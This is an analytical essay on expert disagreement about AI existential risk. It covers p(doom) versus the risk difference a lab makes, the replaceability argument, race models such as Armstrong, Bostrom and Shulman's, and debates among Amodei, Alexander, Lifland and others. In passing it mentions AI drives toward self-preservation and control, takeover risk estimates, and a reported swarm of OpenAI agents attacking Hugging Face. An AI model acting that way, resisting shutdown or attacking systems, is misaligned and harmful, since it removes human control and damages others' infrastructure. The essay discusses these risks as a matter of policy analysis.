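People could agree on the wording of the question and still disagree about what sort of thing AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' attitudes. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each then read either one of three short warnings about powerful technology or a short, ordinary news article about AI, and rated the statements again. Field also asked when, if ever, people should build artificial general intelligence.

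The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and they wanted general intelligence sooner. People in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted development to go slower. When asked whether we can always turn AI off, people who would never build general intelligence averaged 1.8 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while people who wanted it soon averaged 3.4.

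People who knew more about AI safety tended to be more concerned. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) thought that people could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of AI systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on) were also more likely to reject the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak, at 0.23, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Reading the passages changed hardly anyone's mind.

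Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, but worry could just as easily lead people to read it. His sample can't separate these explanations, and it included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported his research.

The clusters help explain why people with different levels of concern want different speeds, but they explain less about why equally worried people disagree. Someone in the tool cluster could reach 10% by imagining terrorists with AI, and someone in the agent cluster could reach it by imagining AI that nobody can stop, so they would want different things done. But Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all fear AI that humans cannot control, and they still made different choices.

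### The disagreements that survive common definitions

Some disagreement about the numbers remains even when everyone uses the same definition. In spring 2023, eleven specialists worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were forecasters with outstanding records, spent eight weeks discussing the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they agreed meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, and the sceptics could summarise the other side's arguments well, which counts against the idea that they disagree because they don't know those arguments.

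The gap narrowed to ten percentage points when the same people considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or in human well-being. The worried group's median was then 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. So the two sides disagreed less about whether AI would eventually do terrible damage than about how soon and how completely. Agreeing on definitions can make a disagreement larger or smaller, depending on which definitions people choose.

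Of the people with similar headline numbers, Amodei and Alex Turner may have the disagreement that is easiest to explain. Turner puts the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three. If Amodei's beliefs resembled the first invented breakdown, he would put that chance at 3%, which would explain why Turner wants the largest training runs slowed while Amodei runs a frontier lab. If they resembled the second, the two men's estimates would be much closer, and their opposite positions would still need explaining. Amodei could clear this up by giving his probability of extinction alone by a specific date.

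Musk and Hinton are a better test. Both put the risk at 10% to 20%, though Hinton means extinction in the coming decades and Musk means a less definite catastrophe. But Musk's rocket and Hinton's car both turn the risk into a personal one, so the two men are considering nearly the same event, and only Musk would get in. Different definitions of doom can't explain that. Musk's reason is that he couldn't stop AI anyway, which is a belief about his own influence, not about the size of the risk.

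Coxon and Hubinger come closest to meaning the same thing. They worked at the same company and were discussing the same technology on the same day. Coxon wrote that AI could "kill us all", and Axios quotes Hubinger's reply that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Both were describing the same catastrophe, so a difference on that point does not explain why Coxon left. But we have no number from Coxon, so he may think the risk is several times higher than Hubinger does, or that the catastrophe will come sooner.

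## Why a probability of catastrophe does not settle what to do

Even if Coxon and Hubinger had both given a 20% probability to the same event over the same ten years, they could still have disagreed about whether to work at Anthropic. People deciding whether to help build AI need to know how much their decision would change the risk, and they can't work that out from the overall probability alone.

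### The risk with an actor and without it

For any actor that might build frontier AI, such as a company or a country, let p1 be the chance of catastrophe if it builds and p0 the chance if it doesn't. The risk difference, p1 minus p0, is positive if building makes catastrophe more likely and negative if building makes it less likely.

A person's p(doom) is an average of p1 and p0, weighted by how likely they think the actor is to build. If q is the chance that it builds, then

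p(doom) = q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0

If someone is sure that a lab will go on building, their q is 1, so p0 drops out and their p(doom) equals p1. Nobody can infer from their p(doom) what they think would happen without the lab, even if they have a firm view about it.

Imagine two people, Ana and Tom, who both expect a certain lab to go on building.

| | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the lab builds (p1) | 20% | 20% |
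| Risk if it does not (p0) | 22% | 18% |
| Stated p(doom) | 20% | 20% |
| Risk difference | −2 points | +2 points |

Ana might think that if the lab stopped, a less careful rival would take its place, while Tom might think the lab mostly makes other developers hurry. If they considered only risk, Ana would want the lab to keep building and Tom would want it to stop. Both positions are consistent with the same p(doom), so a survey asking only for that number would not detect their disagreement.

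The mathematician Timothy Gowers points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the chance of extinction by just 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, Ana's and Tom's two-percentage-point changes, which go in opposite directions, each amount to more than 160 million lives. The figure is the same whether the risk starts at 1% or 30%, so Gowers can calculate it despite being very unsure how worried to be.

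He made the calculation to explain why he had agreed to advise Jacob Tsimerman, who announced just after receiving a Fields Medal that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more good than better mathematical foundations for AI safety, but he still set up an institute to work on the foundations. That makes sense if a mathematician can lower the risk a little by doing mathematics and hardly at all by lobbying for treaties.

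Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within two percentage points. Christiano's estimate varied between 33% and 66% from day to day. But it can be easier to judge whether something changes a risk than to estimate the risk itself. A driver can know that worn brakes make a crash more likely without knowing the chance of a crash. The effect of a frontier lab is harder to judge, and well-informed people disagree about whether a given lab raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe.

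It is also easy to misread p0, which should count only what a company's decision to stop would cause. If Anthropic suddenly stopped building, outsiders might become more worried, because the company might have found something frightening. Their higher estimates would reflect what they had learned, not any danger caused by stopping.

The answer also depends on what the actor would do instead. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assumes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that six more generations of models will take Anthropic past the point where it can stop its own AI. The promise would then give humanity 84 more days. Häggström writes that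 he would normally be grateful for three extra months of life, but that Amodei could abandon the project instead of racing ahead with or without the waits. The promise lowers the risk compared with going full speed but, if Häggström is right about the danger, raises it compared with giving up.

### The plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

The most popular argument that moves from a probability of catastrophe to a decision compares AI to a flight. In the *New York Times* essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on it. The figure came from a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of human extinction or similarly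 severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The analogy later reached the letters page of *The Salt Lake Tribune*, where Kim Johnston's *I don't want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026) asked whether readers would take such a flight.

Hardly anybody would board the plane. A passenger who boards has a 10% chance of dying in a crash (p1), and one who stays in the terminal has practically none (p0), so the risk difference is about ten percentage points. The analogy is persuasive because refusing to board removes the danger.

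A single lab can't remove the danger by refusing to build if other labs carry on. If their work would still leave a 9% risk, the lab adds only one point by building, bringing the risk to 10%. If the risk would be 11% without the lab, refusing to build makes catastrophe more likely. A closer analogy for one lab's choice would have everyone already on the plane and several people fighting over the controls, one of whom is deciding whether to let go. But that analogy is slanted too, because it assumes the plane has taken off, and people who call for a halt think it is still on the runway.

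Harari and his co-authors could fairly reply that they were writing about all of humanity, not one lab. They described companies caught in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane". If every company and country refused to build superintelligence, nobody would die from it, so p0 for humanity might be close to zero. In that case the plane analogy is about right, and p(doom) is roughly the risk that humanity could avoid by refusing.

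Even so, p0 wouldn't be exactly zero. People could still misuse existing AI systems, somebody could secretly build a more dangerous one, and humanity might eventually decide to go ahead. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover in five situations that differ in how much effort people make to prevent one. He put the risk at 7% in the most favourable, where countries agree to slow down and invest heavily in safety, and at up to 75% in the least favourable, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. A person who thought those two situations equally likely, and ignored the other three, would report a p(doom) of 41%, which isn't the risk in either.

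### When one company stops and when everyone stops

Ana could want her lab to keep building AI and also want the whole world to stop. Say she thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if nobody stops, 22% if only her lab stops and 4% if everyone stops. She would keep her lab running but sign a treaty that stopped every lab, including hers.

Three labs could each reason as Ana does, and all three could be right. If one left alone, the risk would rise from 20% to 22%, but if all three left, it would fall to 4%. If each looked only at its own p1 and p0, none would leave, and the risk would stay at 20%.

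The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position close to Ana's in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify any company, including Anthropic, in developing superintelligence. He also thinks the right kind of global prohibition would be good. He still took a job at Anthropic, where he helps design the character of its Claude models. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if its competitors do not.

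Ana's three labs all want a lower risk for everyone, so each would gladly stop if it could count on the others to stop too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Labs that also want the profits or power of coming first could instead be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, strongly rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI development. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that it is wrong to imagine that everyone in the industry wants to slow down but feels forced to race. He still gives humanity roughly even odds of coming through well if it stays this reckless. If some developers race because they want to, reassuring them about their rivals won't stop them, and Ana's 4% is harder to reach.

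In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started a long argument with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies worried about alignment should stop, and their employees should quit, whether or not rivals continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains that Alexander's first choice is a global pause. Alexander doubts that it will happen, though, and thinks that many of the futures in which humanity survives have no global pause. In those futures, he wants the companies that take alignment most seriously to be ahead. He therefore thinks p0 is higher than p1 for such a company, even though the risk would be lowest if everyone stopped.

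*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the analogies Alexander used to defend himself. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but would not ask one to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. He hates war, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender. Pace offers a different comparison, in which the government of Mexico learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it and that a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first. The citizens promise to arrest the cartels and restore democracy once they take power. Pace asks whether the government, after dealing with the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

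Alexander asks what someone inside the contest should do, but Pace gives the choice to the Mexican government, which can stop both sides. The government could be right to arrest everyone even if the citizens had been right that nobody else would stop the cartels. Pace's last analogy does put the reader inside the contest, as an employee of an AI safety company that has started building a doomsday device because it has "more upstanding people" than its competitor. This analogy also exposes a weakness in the comparison with disarmament, because a nuclear arsenal can protect its owner without being used, but a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align could kill the people who built it, however upstanding they were.

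In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that, rather than reasoning about one actor at a time. He reduces Alexander's plan to the argument that powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should hurry to build it first. But every side in a race can think this. An outsider has good reason to be suspicious when several labs each claim to be the careful one whose absence would be a disaster, because they can't all be more careful than the rest. Buterin's test still doesn't require a company to stop alone, because "I will stop if the others do" would also work well if everyone followed it.

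So far p0 has been a fixed number, which assumes that a company's rivals don't respond when it stops. Geoffrey Irving thinks they might well respond. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) he defends a limited pause, in which a company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if nobody follows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 20% if the company never pauses, 10% if it pauses and the others join in, and 21% if they don't and it has to resume from further behind. The pause then lowers the expected risk if the chance of the others joining in is more than one in eleven. Ana could support this kind of pause even if she thinks a permanent solo exit would be a mistake.

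Karnofsky gave a similar answer when asked at what point he would pause if he ran an AI company. In unclear cases, where an AI might be able to take over the world and might want to, he would want to know what a pause could accomplish. It might persuade governments to regulate, or the rest of the industry might dismiss it and carry on.

Some people reject the whole calculation. Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their rivals do. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver must stop rather than slow down. Like the plane, this analogy assumes that refusing removes the danger, because there is only one car. His moral principle doesn't need that assumption, since a person can refuse to help rob a bank without working out whether the gang will manage without them. Mowshowitz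 says he doesn't believe in absolute moral rules, but he still thinks anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason. On his view, a lab that isn't sure whether p0 is above or below p1 should stop.

### Amodei's objection to "grim cosmic dice"

Amodei believes the probability of disaster depends on what builders and governments do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he complains that people imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. A developer can test its safeguards against misuse, train its models carefully, learn to see what is going on inside them and hold one back when something looks wrong. So he asks how to build AI as well as whether to. He writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

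He is surely right that p(doom) depends on what people do. His own estimate of 25%, which he gave a year earlier and may since have changed, therefore depends partly on how he expects people to act. Suppose the risk is 2% if people make the right choices and 50% if they don't. To get 25% overall, he would have to think there was nearly an even chance that people would choose badly. Someone who believed that would have good reason to try to improve those choices, but the 25% doesn't settle whether running a lab is the way to do it.

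An estimate that depends on what people will do can also mislead the people who hear it. Axios reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic because humanity would be more likely to rally as the danger grew. If people relaxed because they heard only that he was optimistic, they would be less likely to rally in the way he expected.

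People who want a pause can agree with Amodei that choices change the risk. Not building more powerful AI is one of those choices, and perhaps the one that changes the risk most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers could make the danger much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices would make the risk very small. Evidence that a company can make a chatbot safe doesn't show that it can make a superintelligence safe.

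Amodei argues for continuing partly because he thinks a company like Anthropic can lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. In the terms used here, he thinks p1 is lower than p0 for Anthropic, though he doesn't quantify the difference. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had already argued that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

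Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered Amodei the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks it would probably take an international agreement too. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as America could without losing.

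So Lifland, like Amodei, would have America build AI if China refused to stop. They disagree about how low the risk can get without a deal, and about whether to stop before finding out if a deal is possible.

### High estimates, low estimates and the range between

Suppose Ana and Tom both raise their estimates of catastrophe to 60%, but for different reasons. Tom has concluded that aligning a superintelligence is so hard that no company will manage it, however careful. He therefore sees little use in helping a careful company and wants everyone to stop. Ana thinks a careful company could probably align one, but she expects a careless company to build superintelligence first. That gives her more reason than before to help the careful company.

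A low estimate doesn't settle what to do either. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% but thinks it would be 1% without a certain lab has a reason to want that lab closed. By Gowers' arithmetic, that difference amounts to over 80 million expected deaths.

A very high or very low p(doom) does, though, limit what anyone can consistently believe about how much stopping would change the risk. If an actor is certain to build, p(doom) equals p1. Since p0 must be between 0% and 100%, stopping can lower the risk by at most p1 and raise it by at most 100% minus p1.

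| Risk if the actor builds (p1) | Most that stopping could lower it | Most that stopping could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 99.9 points |
| 25% | 25 points | 75 points |
| 50% | 50 points | 50 points |
| 99% | 99 points | 1 point |

Someone who puts the risk at 99% can't think that a careful lab makes humanity much safer, because the risk without that lab could be at most one percentage point higher. At Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, a lab could reduce the risk by at most a hundredth of a point by building. People with estimates like these can still disagree about whether stopping would help, but they can hardly argue for building on grounds of safety.

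At the other end, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect a halt to lower it by more than 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of that size would still save eight million lives in expectation, so whether it justifies a halt depends on what humanity would give up by halting. But they could consistently believe that it would be a disaster for their own lab to stop, if they thought that lab was the only thing keeping the risk so low.

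Amodei's 25%, Turner's one in three and Irving's 50% are all far from both 0% and 100%. Someone with any of these estimates could consistently believe that a lab raises the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points by building AI, or that the lab lowers it by ten.

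## The belief that someone else would build it anyway

One common reason for thinking that a frontier lab doesn't add to the risk is the replaceability argument. According to this argument, powerful AI will arrive soon whatever any one company does. If that company stopped, less careful developers would take over its work with little delay. Stopping therefore wouldn't lower the risk, and might raise it.

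People have founded frontier labs on this argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The two men announced OpenAI that December. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

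Anthropic began with much the same idea. According to the blogger Dubach, its founders reasoned that powerful AI was coming whether or not safety-minded labs were at the frontier, so such labs had to be there. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's existence a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. A critic could accept this argument and still deny that powerful AI is coming regardless.

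### How much of the work others would have to replace

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's work adds 4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and that a less careful rival doing the same work would add 5. If the lab leaves and others take up a share r of its work, then

change in risk = 5r − 4 percentage points

| Share of the work that others replace | Change in risk if the lab leaves |
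|---|---|
| 100% | +1 point |
| 80% | 0 |
| 60% | −1 point |
| 0% | −4 points |

If a lab leaves and a rival does all the work it would have done, leaving makes things worse, as the builders say. If the rival does only 60% of that work, leaving makes things better, even though the rival is more dangerous, because the other 40% never gets done. A person can therefore be sure that somebody will build superintelligence and still think a particular lab should stop.

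The break-even share of 80% is 4 divided by 5. If the rival were equally careful, leaving could never do harm. If the rival were twice as dangerous and added 8 points, leaving would do harm once others replaced more than half of the work. Two colleagues could agree that rivals would replace 70% of their lab's work and still disagree about whether to close the lab. The one who thinks a rival would add 5 points expects closure to lower the risk by half a point, and the one who thinks it would add 8 expects closure to raise the risk by 1.6 points.

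These calculations leave out the lab's effect on other companies. If competition from the lab makes them hurry, and this adds another point of risk that would disappear with the lab, then leaving does no harm in the first example, even with full replacement. Any good the lab does through its research or by setting an example counts against leaving.

The calculation is different again for one employee. A company can usually fill a well-paid job, so when someone leaves, it loses the difference between that person and the next-best candidate. The safety researchers Benton described have reason to worry about that difference, because they fear that less conscientious people would replace them. A pretraining researcher like Coxon has less reason to worry, because a less able successor would make models more capable a little more slowly.

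### Whether powerful AI is coming regardless

Altman and Musk planned to start a lab before campaigning for AI regulation, not as a fallback after failing to stop AI. In June 2015 they had a letter about regulation, and Altman suggested waiting to release it until the lab was under way because he suspected more people would then support it. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Altman may have been right that waiting would win more support, but the plan also added another developer to regulate.

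The belief that AI is inevitable can help make it so, because people who hold that belief and are able to build AI have a reason to start. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling". A page earlier, he describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", but he doesn't raise the concern that this belief could also be self-fulfilling.

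Amodei also wrote in that January essay that the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable", a passage that Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes with dismay. Eight months later he was calling on the industry to slow down, on the grounds that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Both are reasons to want a slowdown more, but they don't obviously make one easier to achieve, so his earlier view that it couldn't happen may have depended partly on how little he then thought it would accomplish. He still considers a halt infeasible, though, and expects progress under his own plan to keep seeming fast.

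The builders also have decent evidence for their view. Geo News' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), a Reuters explainer, notes that the Trump administration has rejected calls to slow down for fear of helping China, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are both pursuing stock-market flotations whose value depends on their next models. If either company closed, it's hard to believe that the others would stop. "Someone else will build it" is a much safer prediction in 2026 than it was in 2015, when Altman made it, partly because several people have since acted on it.

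### Talent, money, chips and close rivals

Whether others would replace 60% of a lab's work or all of it depends on what the work needs. In 2015, the scarce resource was researchers. Altman hoped to recruit many of the "top ~50", which suggests he thought a few dozen people could determine who built advanced AI first. Fortune (2023) recounts that Musk persuaded Ilya Sutskever to become OpenAI's chief scientist rather than stay at Google, and fought with Google over him. Both sides seem to have thought he would be hard to replace.

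Researchers are probably easier to replace now. There are far more of them, and AI does a growing part of their job. Anthropic's coding tool produces most of the code in many of the company's internal projects, Geo News reports. Researchers who leave a lab don't automatically join a rival, though. Neither Benton nor Coxon went to a competitor. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in the late summer of 2026, spent the next three months talking to people across the field and then published a critique of the company. But these three left because of their doubts about the race. If a whole company shut, most of its staff would not have such doubts, or would need the income anyway, and other labs would be glad to hire them.

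Money looked like an even higher barrier. According to OpenAI's founders in Fortune (2024), Musk tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla because he thought nothing else could "hold a candle to Google", and even then he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight was small. OpenAI became one without Tesla, and Musk's xAI later went from registration to its first Grok model in about eight months. But xAI had one of the world's richest men behind it, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast an ordinary newcomer could fill a gap. Existing rivals are more likely to fill one, and investors who could no longer back one frontier lab would presumably back another.

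Chips also remain available when a lab closes, because their owner can rent them to another customer. A chip shortage makes it harder for a newcomer to start, but it makes any freed chips more valuable to an established rival. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which makes sense only if a shortage would hold Chinese developers back. If it would, they could not fully replace the work of an American lab that stopped, at least not soon. A supporter of export controls can still say that China would eventually build the same technology, but the argument that someone else would build it anyway needs a stronger claim than that.

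The effect of one lab stopping also depends on the distance between competitors. If the leading lab had a three-month lead and stopped while nobody else changed pace, any given capability would arrive three months later. If a lab in the middle of the pack stopped, the date wouldn't change. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland wants, which is a problem for anyone who wants one company or country to stop alone.

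But rivals may be close behind partly because they copy the leader. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that Anthropic has sped up Chinese developers through distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. If that is right, the leader's exit would slow its followers too, and would delay progress by more than the leader's current lead.

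The estimated delay depends heavily on what exactly stops. Anthropic has delayed its next big pretraining run, and the AI Futures Project's model suggests that a six-week delay of this kind, with other research continuing, would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day waits that Amodei promised would have more effect. If Anthropic kept to them throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, the model suggests they would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Neither case is an exit, since the lab continues its other work, but the first suggests that a lab can stop something that sounds important and barely delay dangerous capabilities.

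### Labs founded to make the race safer

The industry's history is the closest thing to a test of the argument, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded by people who feared what others would build.

OpenAI's founders feared Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", Tom's Hardware reports. The founders also planned limits on OpenAI itself. In November 2015, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI has published.

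Musk hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, but after leaving he complained about what it had become, as Fortune reported. In 2023 he launched xAI. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence that shared human interests. Anthropic's founders had meanwhile left OpenAI to build AI more responsibly. The one company Altman had worried about in 2015 had become four by 2023, three of which were founded because someone didn't trust the others to build AI.

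The newcomers very likely sped up AI development. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2017, so Google could surely have built something like ChatGPT. But it opened its chatbot to the public only in March 2023, nearly four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a scramble. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says Anthropic has tried, imperfectly, to manage that tension for six years.

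Zarkesh is harsher, saying Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race, both by pushing the frontier itself and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh writes that the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so the early part of this account is second-hand. In the letter, Zarkesh also gives Anthropic considerable credit for publishing alignment research and moving many capabilities researchers to safety, which makes the criticism easier to believe.

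This history undermines the assumption that a new lab merely takes over work that was going to happen anyway, since the lab's presence made some of that work happen sooner. It doesn't settle whether the founders were wrong. Nobody can rerun the decade with Google alone in the lead, and a Google without rivals might have been slower but also more secretive.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

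In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled why extra competitors might be dangerous even if all of them would like to be safe. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

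A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

The simplest case is the one where nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. Say every team has chosen the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is that it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

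s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if that formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. If capability varies a lot between teams (a high μ), skimping gains little and safety rises.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

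| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and so will a leader who can see a rival close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case the weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

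With five teams, full enmity and no information, the risk in the model falls from 80% to 75% if one team leaves and nobody takes its place. If somebody does, the risk stays at 80%. The builders' claim that leaving is pointless therefore holds in the model under full replacement. The model doesn't support their further claim that leaving makes things worse, because every team in it has the same motives and none is more careful than the rest. Safety depends on competitive pressure, so even a team that means well cuts corners.

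That is too bleak a description of real companies, some of which have given up time or money for safety, but it fits one recent episode well. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic then dropped that commitment, citing "a collective action problem".

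The model also bears on whether labs should tell each other how far they have got. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, some of the most closely guarded information in the industry, and Zarkesh calls this an olive branch. If two labs each know only their own capability, disclosing it to each other lowers the risk from 56% to 42% in the table's case of moderate enmity, where the labs already partly trust each other, but raises it from 33% to 42% with full enmity and μ = 2. Openness can also build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge when they warn that secrecy may get in the way of agreements, but the formulas leave this out because they hold enmity fixed.

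### An argument that every lab can use

The replaceability argument also depends on the claim that whoever takes over would be less careful. When Anthropic changed its policy, it reasoned that if one developer paused and others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a later version, Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. This forecast is reasonable, but any competitor could use it to justify the same decision. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, although it judges that being honest about constraints is better than keeping promises nobody will honour.

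Every lab can argue that someone worse would take over its work if it stopped, and they could all be right if that someone were a reckless newcomer or a government none of them trusts. Reuters reports that many researchers call the race a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky rejects that label, but labs can get stuck in a race that none of them could make safer by quitting on its own.

Being in the trap doesn't necessarily justify building AI. An arms dealer may be right that another dealer would supply the same warlord, but most people would still hold him responsible for what he sold. Häggström holds AI labs to the same standard. Even if, as some builders reply, only the difference they make matters, the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose to enter the trap, and each made it a bit harder for the others to get out. The excuse is better for someone deciding today whether to close an existing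 lab than it was for someone deciding whether to open one.

Zarkesh found that Anthropic had an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI, because the more charitable it became about them, the harder it would be to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. A lab that races only because it must should instead welcome evidence that its rivals are more responsible than it feared. Anthropic's staff also had a personal incentive to think this way, because people who have built their lives around doing good don't enjoy suspecting that their work does harm. Zarkesh admits to having reasoned this way too, and to not seeing how much until after leaving.

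## Confidence that one's own presence makes the outcome safer

Many people at frontier labs believe that a rival would do the same work if they stopped, and also that their own lab, or their own job, makes everyone safer. Both beliefs can be true. If a lab closed and an equally careful rival immediately took over all its model-building, the danger from those models would be the same, but the world would lose whatever the lab had been doing to make other companies' models safer.

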